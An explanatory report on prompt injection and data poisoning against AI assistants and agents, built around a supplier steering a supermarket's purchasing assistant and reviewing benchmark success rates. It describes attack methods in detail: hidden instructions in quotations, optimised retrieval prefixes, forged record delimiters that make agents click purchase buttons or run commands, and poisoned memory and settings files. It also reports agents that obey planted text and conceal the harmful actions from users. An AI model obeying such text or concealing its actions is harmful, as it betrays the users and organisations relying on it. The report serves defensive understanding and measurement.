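# Prompt injection and data poisoning: how exposed a single AI model is, and whether using several models helps

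## What are prompt injection and data poisoning?

Prompt injection and data poisoning are attacks on AI systems carried out through text. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material that a language model processes during a task, and the model follows them instead of, or alongside, its operators' instructions. In data poisoning, the attacker plants material in a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Neither attack requires breaking into a computer, and often the attacker only needs to publish a web page, send an email or write a product review.

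A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly produces one more token and adds it to the end. In a chatbot or an office assistant, the user's request is only part of that text. The application's developer also writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, which might tell the model what its job is and what it must refuse. The application joins the system prompt, the user's request and any documents the task needs into one sequence, which the model continues.

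### One sequence of tokens

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes the same point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, writing that inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'".

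Developers use special markers to show where the system prompt, the user's turn and search results begin and end, and they train the model to give some parts more weight than others. This makes the model more likely to follow the right instructions but doesn't guarantee it, so a sentence from a stranger's web page can still work as an order.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned this observation into a theorem. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a given token gets the same embedding whether it came from the developer or from a stranger. Take some representation inside the model and ask how well the best possible detector could tell, from that alone, whether its source was trusted. If trusted and untrusted sources are equally common, the detector errs with probability

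$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if trusted and untrusted text produce entirely different representations and 0 if the two are indistinguishable. At TV = 0.9 the detector still errs 5% of the time, and an attacker can go looking for the wordings that cause the errors. For raw embeddings some overlap is certain, since developers and strangers use the same words. Deeper in the model, each token's representation has absorbed its position and its neighbours, labels included, and there the proof assumes an overlap instead of deriving one.

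Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activity. They then ran the classifier on text whose style and label disagreed. In a short conversation about gardening, processed by the open model gpt-oss-20b, passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning, both under the correct labels and when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's words. Style also outweighed the label in other models.

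The theorem is about perfect prevention, so it does not show how often attacks succeed in practice. It also does not cover systems in which a program outside the model decides whether to allow an action.

### Retrieval, tools and agents

A model's training data stops at some date and usually excludes a company's private files. Many applications supply the missing information through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents for each question and adds them to the model's input. In the usual arrangement, described in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), an embedding model turns the question and every document in a collection into vectors. Software ranks the documents by how closely the direction of their vectors matches that of the question's vector, then passes the top few to the language model. Because this ranking measures relevance, a document's author can write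 it to rank highly.

Applications can also give a model tools: programs for searching the web, sending an email or placing an order, which the model calls by writing a request in a fixed format. An agent is a model that calls tools over several steps to finish a task. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, a study of shopping agents, write the loop down as follows. At step $t$ the agent's input is the history

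$$h_t = \{x, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t\}$$

where $x$ is the user's task, each $o$ is something the agent has observed, such as a web page, and each $a$ is an action it has taken. The next action depends on all of it. A page from step 2 can therefore still be in the input at step 9, beside the user's request.

Agents also increase the harm an injection can do. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a June 2026 conference talk by security researcher Ariel Fogel, who pointed out that a successful injection used to produce a bad answer and can now set off a chain of real actions.

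### Where the terms come from

The security company Preamble privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, some months before it had its present name, and at first called it "command injection", according to Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class*. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) credits the report to Jon Cefalu. The public learned of the flaw that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter. He had asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to drop the translation and print a taunt, and the model printed the taunt. The model printed it again after he added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks.

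A day later, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection. SQL is a language for commanding databases. If a website builds a command by inserting text that a visitor typed, a malicious visitor can type something that the database then executes. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture. David C calls the comparison dangerous because it leads developers to expect a fix that may never come.

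In these first examples, the attacker and the user were the same person. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks where they are different people. An attacker could put instructions in a web page or an email that somebody else's assistant would later fetch.

### Four routes for one supplier

Suppose a supermarket chain uses an assistant to choose a packaging supplier. The system prompt tells the assistant to rank suppliers on price, quality and delivery record, but one supplier wants the contract even if it isn't the best choice. *Flowr* (2026) describes a similar purchasing agent for large supermarket chains, in which a language model weighs suppliers' quality history, reliability and prices, drafts the orders and passes them to a person for approval.

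The supplier has four routes, which differ in when it acts and in what it changes.

| Route | When the attacker acts | What changes | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | During the attacker's own session | The user's message | The session closes |
| Indirect prompt injection | Before the model reads the content | A page, email or file | Someone removes the text |
| Retrieval poisoning | Before someone asks the question | The collection that the model searches | Someone finds and deletes the documents |
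| Training-data poisoning | Before or during training | The model itself | Developers retrain or repair the model |

If the chain lets suppliers submit offers by chatting with the assistant, the supplier's sales manager can simply type an instruction to ignore the ranking rules and put this offer first. That is direct prompt injection: the user's instructions override the developer's. (A jailbreak is a close relative, in which the user tries to get round restrictions on what the model may produce.)

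Most buyers, however, will not give their suppliers a chat window. The supplier can instead write the same instruction into its quotation or product page, perhaps in white text on a white background, where the assistant will read it when a purchasing clerk asks for a comparison. This is indirect prompt injection. The clerk has made an honest request and sees an ordinary quotation. David C gives a similar example, in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve it.

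Retrieval poisoning targets the collection of documents that the assistant searches and leaves the model itself unchanged. The chain might keep an archive of reviews, delivery reports and trade articles, and the supplier might get a few invented ones into it, worded to match the questions a buyer is likely to ask. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, covers both false information and malicious instructions in such documents. If the documents contain instructions, the attack is also an indirect prompt injection. A filter that looks for instructions won't detect documents that contain only false information, and a human buyer who read them might well have believed them too.

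Training-data poisoning starts much earlier, when developers collect text from the open web. Outsiders can put corrupted material there and wait for the collecting software to pick it up, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) explains. NIST describes a more deliberate method: some training sets are published as lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The supplier would fill those pages with text that links its name to reliability. If this works, the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, will contain a preference for the supplier. When the clerk asks for a comparison months later, the input will contain no planted document to find.

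Attackers have long tried to promote products by poisoning data, as the supplier does here. Goldblum and colleagues describe attacks in which fake users submit ratings so that a recommendation system suggests a particular product to real customers. A poisoner can also create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, the assistant might rank suppliers fairly unless the input contains a certain product code.

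### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as its attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attempts that achieve the goal}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

An attack's success rate depends heavily on the attacker's goal. A supplier using the same hidden text against the same assistant will succeed more often if the goal is a place on the shortlist than if it is a signed order.

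An attack's success rate also needs a baseline, at least when the attacker's goal could be met without an attack. If the assistant would have put the supplier first in 10 comparisons out of 100 anyway, an attack that succeeds 30 times has changed about 20 outcomes. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, reports a test with such a baseline from Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The researchers altered only a product's image, and the agent's rate of choosing that product rose from 10% to 76.67%. Password theft doesn't need this correction, because an assistant that isn't under attack should never send passwords out.

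Wang and colleagues also count how often the attack disrupts the user's task. An attack can achieve its goal and disrupt the task, or disrupt the task without achieving its goal. It can also achieve its goal while the task finishes normally, which they call "stealthy parasitism". The supplier would want this last outcome, in which the clerk receives a neat ranking on time but with the wrong company at the top.

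### Three parts of exposure

How exposed an AI system is depends on how easily an attack succeeds, how many people or decisions it affects, and how long it lasts before someone notices.

How easy an attack is depends on what the attacker can control and how often they can try. NIST classifies attackers by whether they can send queries to the model, alter the pages and documents it will read, or alter its training data. The supplier controls its own quotation but probably not the chain's archive, and it can't count on influencing a future training set. An attack that works one time in ten has a probability of $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries.

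Attacks vary far more in their reach. An instruction in one quotation affects one purchase, while the same instruction in a trade directory could affect every chain whose assistant consults it. Developers build many applications on a few large general models, and NIST notes that weaknesses in one of these models can affect many applications and their users. In this report, a central model is one that many users or decisions depend on, so that one successful attack can reach all of them. Greshake and colleagues already wrote of "millions of benign users" in 2023.

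Obvious failures tend to be short. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users publicly poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and the company took it down at once. A subtler failure, such as a biased ranking of packaging suppliers, would not attract such attention. In Wang and colleagues' tests with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks aimed at the user succeeded in roughly half of the runs and left the user's task largely intact, so a check that the task was complete would have missed them. Planted text can also outlast the session that first picked it up. MITRE's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* warns that it may stay in an organisation's systems for a long time and affect several users and tools, and Greshake and colleagues describe injections that get copied into an assistant's long-term memory. Poisoned training data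 may be the hardest to find, because the corpus is so large.

Multiplying the three parts gives the expected number of steered decisions. If the supplier's text steers 30% of the comparisons it touches, the chain's assistant makes 20 such comparisons a day, and nobody notices for ten days, the expected number is 0.3 × 20 × 10 = 60. Catching the attack after one day would cut that to 6, as would lowering the success rate to 3%. The actual number could be far from the average, however. If the same model processes the same text every time, all 200 comparisons may turn out the same way, with a 30% chance that all are steered and a 70% chance that none are.

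## How does retrieved text redirect an answer or an action?

Suppose the packaging supplier has got a document into the supermarket chain's archive. Three things still have to happen before the document wins a contract. The search must return it when the clerk asks for a comparison ($R$), the model must act on it ($A$), and the clerk must notice nothing wrong ($U$). The chance of a steered decision that nobody catches is then

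$$P = P(R)\times P(A\mid R)\times P(U\mid R,A)$$

Chances of 90%, 50% and 80% multiply to 36%. An experimenter who pastes the planted text straight into the model's input skips the first factor, as many early tests of indirect prompt injection did.

### Getting into the top few results

To rank documents, a retrieval system usually scores each one by the cosine of the angle between the question's vector, $E(q)$, and the document's, $E(d)$:

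$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(d)\rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. Only the $k$ highest-scoring documents reach the language model, so the supplier's text doesn't have to be a good match as long as it scores higher than the genuine document in $k$-th place.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted text must meet. It must rank among the top $k$ results for the target question (the retrieval condition), and a model that reads only this text must give the attacker's answer (the generation condition). These can conflict, since a copy of the question ranks very well but contains no answer. The researchers therefore built each text from two pieces. One was a short passage supporting the false answer, written by a language model. The other, for attackers who know nothing about the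 search system, was the question itself.

Researchers planted five texts for each of 100 questions in a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. Each text combined the question with a false passage. The system, running Google's PaLM 2, gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. The search always returned texts containing the question alone, but these produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. The false passage alone produced it 69% of the time, because the search returned only about half of the copies.

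The 97% success rate comes from a test that favored the attacker. The system retrieved five passages per question and the attacker had planted five, so the model read almost nothing else. Success fell when the system retrieved more than five and genuine passages came in. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* reports that the same attack with a single planted document succeeded 58% of the time on the open model LLaMA-2-7B, where Zou and colleagues had reached 97% with five. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also allows the attacker only one text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks, so the wording of that text matters a lot. The models in Zou and colleagues' tests are now several generations old.

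Commands are less likely to be retrieved than false facts. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* tested a command to answer "yes" to everything, planted in 11 standard document collections, and the search never returned it for an ordinary question. A false passage about delivery times resembles a question about delivery times, but an all-purpose command doesn't resemble the questions people usually ask.

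They solved this by adding a prefix of about ten tokens, chosen only to raise the similarity score. A program draws 5,000 random prefixes and scores each one, with the command attached, against the target question. It keeps the best fifth, makes their tokens more likely in the next draw, and repeats this for 30 rounds. The attacker only has to query the embedding model, which companies such as OpenAI sell as a service, and needs no access to the collection or the language model. One prefix cost as little as $0.21. With such a prefix, a single planted text almost always reached the top five in seven of the collections. In the harder collections, the prefix typically needed around 15 tokens for the text to reach the top five more than 80% of the time.

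The size of the collection made no visible difference to the attack's success, but the quality of the competing genuine documents did. The researchers measured that quality by the score of the fifth-best genuine document, which averaged about 0.64 in a small medical collection where the attack never failed, and was as high as 0.82 for failed attacks on a large collection of web passages. On this evidence, the supplier would do better to target questions that few documents answer well. If the chain's archive holds 400 articles on cardboard boxes and two on compostable trays, trays are the better target.

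The method requires the attacker to guess the question, though a purchasing clerk's questions are not hard to guess. It also helps to know the embedding model. Prefixes built on a small Qwen model reached the top five only 10% of the time when the system used OpenAI's embeddings. Prefixes built on OpenAI's embeddings averaged 74% when the system used other models. The researchers did not test systems that add keyword search or use another model to re-rank the results.

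They tested the attack from start to finish on a real archive of emails from the energy company Enron, using ten questions that the archive's owner might plausibly ask. For each question they planted one email, and the search returned it in at least 98% of runs. How often the attack then succeeded depended on the instruction in the email. An agent running GPT-4o sent a phishing link to the user's entire contact list in 98% of runs, but gave the attacker's chosen answer in only 16% and ran a script to steal login keys in 2%. In a system that divided the work among several agents, the script ran in 80% of runs. So even when the search almost always returns the planted email, the attack's overall success rate can be very low or very high.

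### Commands, false facts and false data

Once the planted text is in the model's input, it can work in three ways. It can be a command, such as to put this supplier first. It can be a false fact, such as an invented on-time delivery rate of 99%. Or it can be false data that imitates a record the assistant has reason to trust. For example, the supplier might fill the comments box of its quotation with text laid out like an entry in the chain's own delivery log. The model would then read a favorable entry that the chain's employees didn't write.

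Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, named and tested attacks with false data. They divide an agent's input into instructions $I$, trusted data $D_T$ and untrusted data $D_U$. Trusted data comes from the tools themselves: the sender's address on an email, the author's name on a comment, the log of tools that have already run. Untrusted data is whatever an outsider can fill in, such as the body of the email. The attacker can add text $A$ only to the untrusted part, written $D_U\Vert A$. When a command succeeds, the model behaves as if $A$ were among its instructions:

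$$\mathrm{LLM}(I,(D_T,\,D_U\Vert A))\approx \mathrm{LLM}(I\Vert A,\,(D_T,D_U))$$

When false data succeeds, the instructions stay as they were and $A$ passes for trusted data:

$$\mathrm{LLM}(I,(D_T,\,D_U\Vert A))\approx \mathrm{LLM}(I,(D_T\Vert A,\,D_U))$$

Brackets, quotation marks and line breaks show where one record ends and the next begins. In this attack, the attacker types imitations of them into a field such as the email body. Conventional software treats an imitation as real only if it is exact, so programmers protect it by altering any such marks that outsiders type. Language models can also accept inexact imitations. GPT-5.2 returned the attacker's value in 41.8% of tests with altered quotation marks, and in 38.8% when an unrelated symbol replaced them. Layout mattered more. A complete fake record succeeded in 31% to 43% of tests across the six models, while loose fake fields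 succeeded in 12% to 20%. On descriptions of web pages, the attack's success rate ranged from 33% to 100%.

The researchers also tried the attack on commercial products. A product review contained a fake entry for a "read more" button, with the ID number of the page's real "buy now" button. Three browsing agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, could be made to click "buy now" while summarising reviews. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas resisted because it numbers the buttons at random. The attack also worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. There, the attacker's comment on a software project appeared to contain a second comment, by the project's maintainer. The user had asked for the maintainer's fix only, and the agent treated the attacker's command as that fix and ran it.

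In all these cases the agent is still doing what the user asked, so defences that look for instructions miss the attack. Choi and colleagues compared 108 attacks using false data with 935 ordinary injected commands against an agent running GPT-5.2. Without any added defence, the commands succeeded 0.2% of the time and the false data 49.1%. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter trained to recognise injected instructions, flagged 326 of the commands and none of the false data. AlignmentCheck, which uses a model to judge whether the agent's actions fit the user's request, missed 94 of the 108 false-data attacks because the actions did fit the request.

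The gap between 0.2% and 49.1% probably overstates how much safer models generally are against commands than against false data. The commands came from a public benchmark that developers have known about since 2024, while the false data was new. The filter's failure is stronger evidence because it follows from what the filter is designed to detect.

Sometimes the attacker doesn't need a fake record. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that carries out exactly the steps its user intended but sends the transfer to a bank account the attacker supplied, as in invoice fraud.

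### What the user sees

Many agents ask the user to approve risky actions, but in Choi and colleagues' tests these requests did little to help the user catch the attack. Claude in Chrome asked whether it could click on an element without saying which element or why. The coding agents did show their reasoning, but it was based on the forged comment, so they told the user that the maintainer had recommended the command. To find the forgery, the user would have had to open the original page, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

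Warnings can also mislead. AlignmentCheck referred the remaining 14 of the 108 attacks to a human, but in 13 of them it gave a reason unrelated to the planted data. A reviewer who checked that reason would find nothing wrong and might well approve.

A false fact may change an answer without any suspicious step for the clerk to approve. The clerk asks for a ranking and gets one that quotes a false delivery rate from a document that is actually in the archive. Citing the source helps only if the clerk opens it and has some reason to doubt it.

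### Memory and configuration files

The attacks described so far happen within one task. Many assistants also have a memory, where they keep notes about the user and past work to consult in later sessions. If the planted text gets into those notes, the attacker no longer needs the original document.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, planted false memories about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand, by hiding text in documents that the user asked the assistant to process. When the assistant managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about preferences and behaviour, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. For memories meant to change what an agent does with its tools, the figures were 91.5% and 6.5%.

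Relevance also matters when a system searches stored memories. A separate model that selected the memories picked the false one at least 90% of the time in later conversations on a related subject, and at most 18% of the time in unrelated ones. Across all the steps of the attack, 41% to 74% of the attacks on preferences and behaviour worked in related conversations, depending on the model, as did 3% to 66% of those on tool use. The researchers also tried 25 of their successful attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 planted the memory on each. This shows that the laboratory set-up was realistic, but because the researchers had picked attacks that already worked, it does not show that 96% of all attempts would succeed.

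How an agent's memory is built makes a large difference. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added one planted instruction to one tool result in the first session of an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna, then gave the agent ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They tested five memory systems, each with the original planted text and with a version that another model had revised to suit that system.

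| Memory system | Runs in which the text was stored | Later tasks in which it was retrieved | Later tasks in which the attacker's goal was met | The same, with revised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

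Mem0 has a language model extract facts from each session, and this step often dropped the planted instruction. Graphiti stored the text but mostly retrieved short statements about how things are related, which didn't include the instruction. Revising the text helped least with Graphiti.

Planted text also multiplied, because an agent that acts on a poisoned note may write a new note about what it did. With the revised text in A-MEM, about 63% of the tasks that retrieved poisoned notes retrieved at least one of these later notes. Deleting only the original entry would have left the later notes in memory.

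Filling the memory with harmless conversations first offered some protection. When Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 of them and then mixed tasks from all four areas, the attacker achieved the goal in at most 5.3% of later tasks, the rate for Memora. Letta's rate fell to zero, from about 15% on the mixed tasks without that history. But in Memora the attack still worked at least once in 45% of the runs, and one payment to the wrong account may be all the attacker wants. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average success rate of about 50% across two agents and finds that agents that read and write their memory more aggressively are easier to poison.

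Some agents keep standing notes in files that they load in full at every start, so text planted there reaches the model without a search having to retrieve it. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines the software that gathers these files and assembles the model's input. This software labels each piece of input, and the labels form a ranking from the developer's rules, which carry the most weight with the model, down to tool results. A web page enters as a tool result, but if its text gets the agent to copy a line into a memory or settings file, that line can return with a higher rank the next time the agent starts. It can also spread from one session to every project on the user's computer. Li and colleagues found 282 sources of input open to such attacks in 12 agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex.

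Once the line is in the file, the agent cannot tell whether the user or an intruder wrote it (*Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026). Restarting the agent doesn't help either. In tests from *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), a malicious add-on switched off security controls in a settings file, which the agent then reloaded at each start. Conventional malware already hides in such files. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a program from May 2026 that wrote itself into the start-up settings of coding agents.

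### Why a false fact is hard to call an attack

No command belongs in a supplier's quotation, so the chain can set a rule that text from suppliers may never change the assistant's task. A tester can check this by adding a command to a document and seeing whether the assistant follows it. The chain can't set a similar rule for facts, because the assistant retrieves documents in order to use the facts in them. For example, it is supposed to change its ranking when a delivery record changes.

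In the notation above, a supplier's false claim stays in the untrusted data, and the model reads it as a supplier's claim. It is an attack because the claim is untrue and the supplier knows it. A reader can't determine either from the text, since an outdated figure, an honest mistake and a deliberate lie may use the same words. Choi and colleagues mention a study in which job applicants' CVs contained invented experience, hidden from human readers, to sway a screening model. The hiding makes this look like an attack on the model, but most people would call it lying on a CV if the same invented job were printed in ordinary type.

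OpenAI's descriptions of prompt injection show that malicious instructions and misinformation are hard to separate. *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attack by its "malicious instructions", but one of its examples is an email whose "misinformation" tricks the model into finding and sharing bank statements. *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* acknowledges that for well-developed attacks, spotting a malicious input is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

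This also affects what researchers can measure. Zou and colleagues chose questions with one known answer so that they could count wrong answers. A question like "which supplier is the most reliable?" has no known correct answer, and a ranking that has shifted by one place may reflect an attack or a reasonable reading of the evidence. An attacker also loses little by planting false facts instead of commands. In one of the collections Zou and colleagues tested, where the search returned nearly all the planted texts of both kinds, commands succeeded 93% of the time and false facts 99%.

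A defender can still compare sources. In those tests, false facts succeeded less often when genuine passages outnumbered planted ones. Some defences build on this by having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers. This requires enough genuine passages, and there may be none about compostable trays.

False data is easier to define, because there is a record of where it came from. Software outside the model can track whether the delivery log contains an entry. The strictest system of this kind that Choi and colleagues tested stopped all 108 attacks, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 86.5% to 36.5%. Tracking the origin of a false fact would show only that it came from the supplier, which the clerk already knew.

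## How often do injections succeed against current models?

Published success rates for injected commands against leading models range from about 0.1% of attempts to more than 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in who wrote the attacks and which attempts the testers counted.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with help from AI companies and from government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, but participants saw the models only under random names.

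Each of the 41 scenarios began partway through a task. The participant could read the whole conversation so far, knew exactly which action the attack had to trigger, and wrote the text for one marked spot, such as the body of an email. The agent then had one turn, in which it could call several tools. In one scenario, the user had asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant's text, placed in a marketing email, had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

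An attack normally counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it. A program checked for the action, and then a language model scored the agent's final reply on up to three criteria, one of which was always that the reply revealed nothing about the injection. Most scenarios used both checks, but seven checked only the action and two checked only the reply.

The published rates exclude many attacks in which the agent took the harmful action but its reply failed the check. These attacks can still do damage, since a user who learns of a bank transfer from the agent's summary may be too late to stop it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% of harmful actions passed the check, so its published rate of 0.5% corresponds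 to harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable of the 13 models, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the least. Attacks succeeded almost as rarely against Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%) as against Opus, and more often against Moonshot's Kimi K2 (4.8%). Excluding four scenarios from a pilot round, participants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios and against Opus in 13.

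These rates divide successes by every attempt, including drafts that a participant tried once and never sent for judging. Participants submitted 67,634 attacks for judging, and 12.8% of those succeeded.

Attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents that used tools such as email or shop software, 3.13% against agents that operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and 2.51% against coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the rate was lower for coding agents because the coding scenarios, which were built from real transcripts, were more like the models' safety training data. The order was different for some models. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of computer-use attempts, nearly double its rate with tools. Opus 4.5 was also most vulnerable in computer use, at 1.1%.

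More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, the correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, was −0.31. If there were no link, a correlation at least that strong would still turn up by chance about three times in ten, though a comparison of so few models could easily miss a moderate link. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, yet attacks succeeded almost twice as often against one as against the other. Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than raw capability.

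The number of successful attacks on each model also rose almost linearly with the number of attempts, so even the strongest models were still vulnerable after three weeks of attacks. For some models, the success rate increased between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, probably because participants had found a template that worked in many scenarios and were reusing it.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because a real attacker seldom sees the conversation or knows which tool to name. The organisers also asked companies to switch off the filters that normally surround their models. But participants could not build up an attack over several turns, and the rates average over all their attempts, so a skilled attacker could do better.

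Most of the models also ran without "thinking", the written reasoning that many models produce before they act. Thinking may help a little. When the researchers tried a set of proven attacks on Kimi K2, 35% worked without thinking and 30% with it. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had thinking on throughout the competition and still did worst.

### Why shopping agents did so much worse

Wang and colleagues measured success rates of 42% to 69% for indirect injections in StakeBench, their benchmark for shopping agents. They planted instructions in the reviews, ratings and product details of a working test shop, and ran 156 such cases three times on each of four agents. Each agent paired one of two browser programs, NanoBrowser or BrowserUse, with one of two models.

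| Browser program | Model | Indirect injections that succeeded | Direct injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | GPT-5 | 41.67% | 79.01% |
| NanoBrowser | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.59% | 85.80% |
| BrowserUse | GPT-5 | 52.99% | 92.28% |
| BrowserUse | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.85% | 76.85% |

Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the success rate of indirect injections by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser and by less than one point in BrowserUse. The success rate against a model therefore depends on the agent program that uses it.

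Both studies tested GPT-5. In the Arena, it took the harmful action in only 1% to 3% of attempts, even before the check for concealment in its reply. In StakeBench, which did not require concealment, attacks on it succeeded 42% and 53% of the time. So neither the choice of model nor the concealment rule can explain most of the gap between the studies.

Much of the difference probably comes from how the attacks were selected. The Arena's figures include every failed draft. Wang and colleagues started with a much larger pool of attack templates, tried them on two other models, and discarded many that were implausible, repetitive or hard to judge. They kept 13 for indirect injection, which they describe as reliably executable on real agents. The Arena's rates also rose, to between 2.5% and 53% depending on the model, when Dziemian and colleagues reran only attacks that had already succeeded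 against at least one model.

Success also depends on how closely the attacker's goal matches the user's. Wang and colleagues tested variations of an attack that pushed the agent to buy a particular product. When the product was the kind the user wanted, the attack succeeded 71% of the time on BrowserUse and 79% on NanoBrowser. For a product from another category, the rates fell to 31% and 28%. When the planted text asked for something other than a purchase, the rates were 6% and 28%. The Arena's harmful actions were also related to the user's task, but they were plainly against the user's interests, like hiding a contract deadline. The packaging supplier would have an easier job than the Arena's attackers, because the clerk has asked for a packaging supplier and the planted text recommends one.

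StakeBench may understate how often attacks succeed against agents that are better at shopping, because a more competent agent will reach more of the text that attackers have planted. On BrowserUse, the attack succeeded 70.8% of the time in the full purchase task, where some agents got lost before reaching the planted text. It succeeded 97.2% of the time when the agent started at that text.

The Arena estimates how often a motivated person's next attempt works, while StakeBench estimates how often an attack works once someone has prepared and tested it. StakeBench therefore better describes the risk from an attacker who has time to prepare. Both studies tested models from 2025, so their rankings are weak evidence of which current model is safest.

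### The September 2026 results

AI companies publish test results for a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, includes a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its competitions and ran itself. The benchmark has 1,804 attacks, chosen because they had worked on many models, across 37 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, single attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4% and 4.8%. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%.

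Nearly all of Fable 5.1's failures came in computer use, where the failure rate after 15 attempts was 4.1%. It was 0.3% in coding and zero with tools. The comparison between companies is inexact because Anthropic's models ran with its filters against cyber and biological misuse, and Anthropic could say only that other companies' public services "may or may not include additional safeguards". Fable 5.1's result was about the same with and without the filters' intervention.

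Because an attacker can't improve a fixed set of attacks, Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios. Shade made 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and computer use tests. A separate browser test made ten attempts per scenario, using attacks first developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded, with thinking on and without Anthropic's extra detectors for injected text.

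| Model | Coding, earlier Shade | Coding, stronger Shade | Computer use, Shade | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 0.07% | 2.64% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.50% | 6.04% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.18% | 2.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 2.25% | 0.28% |

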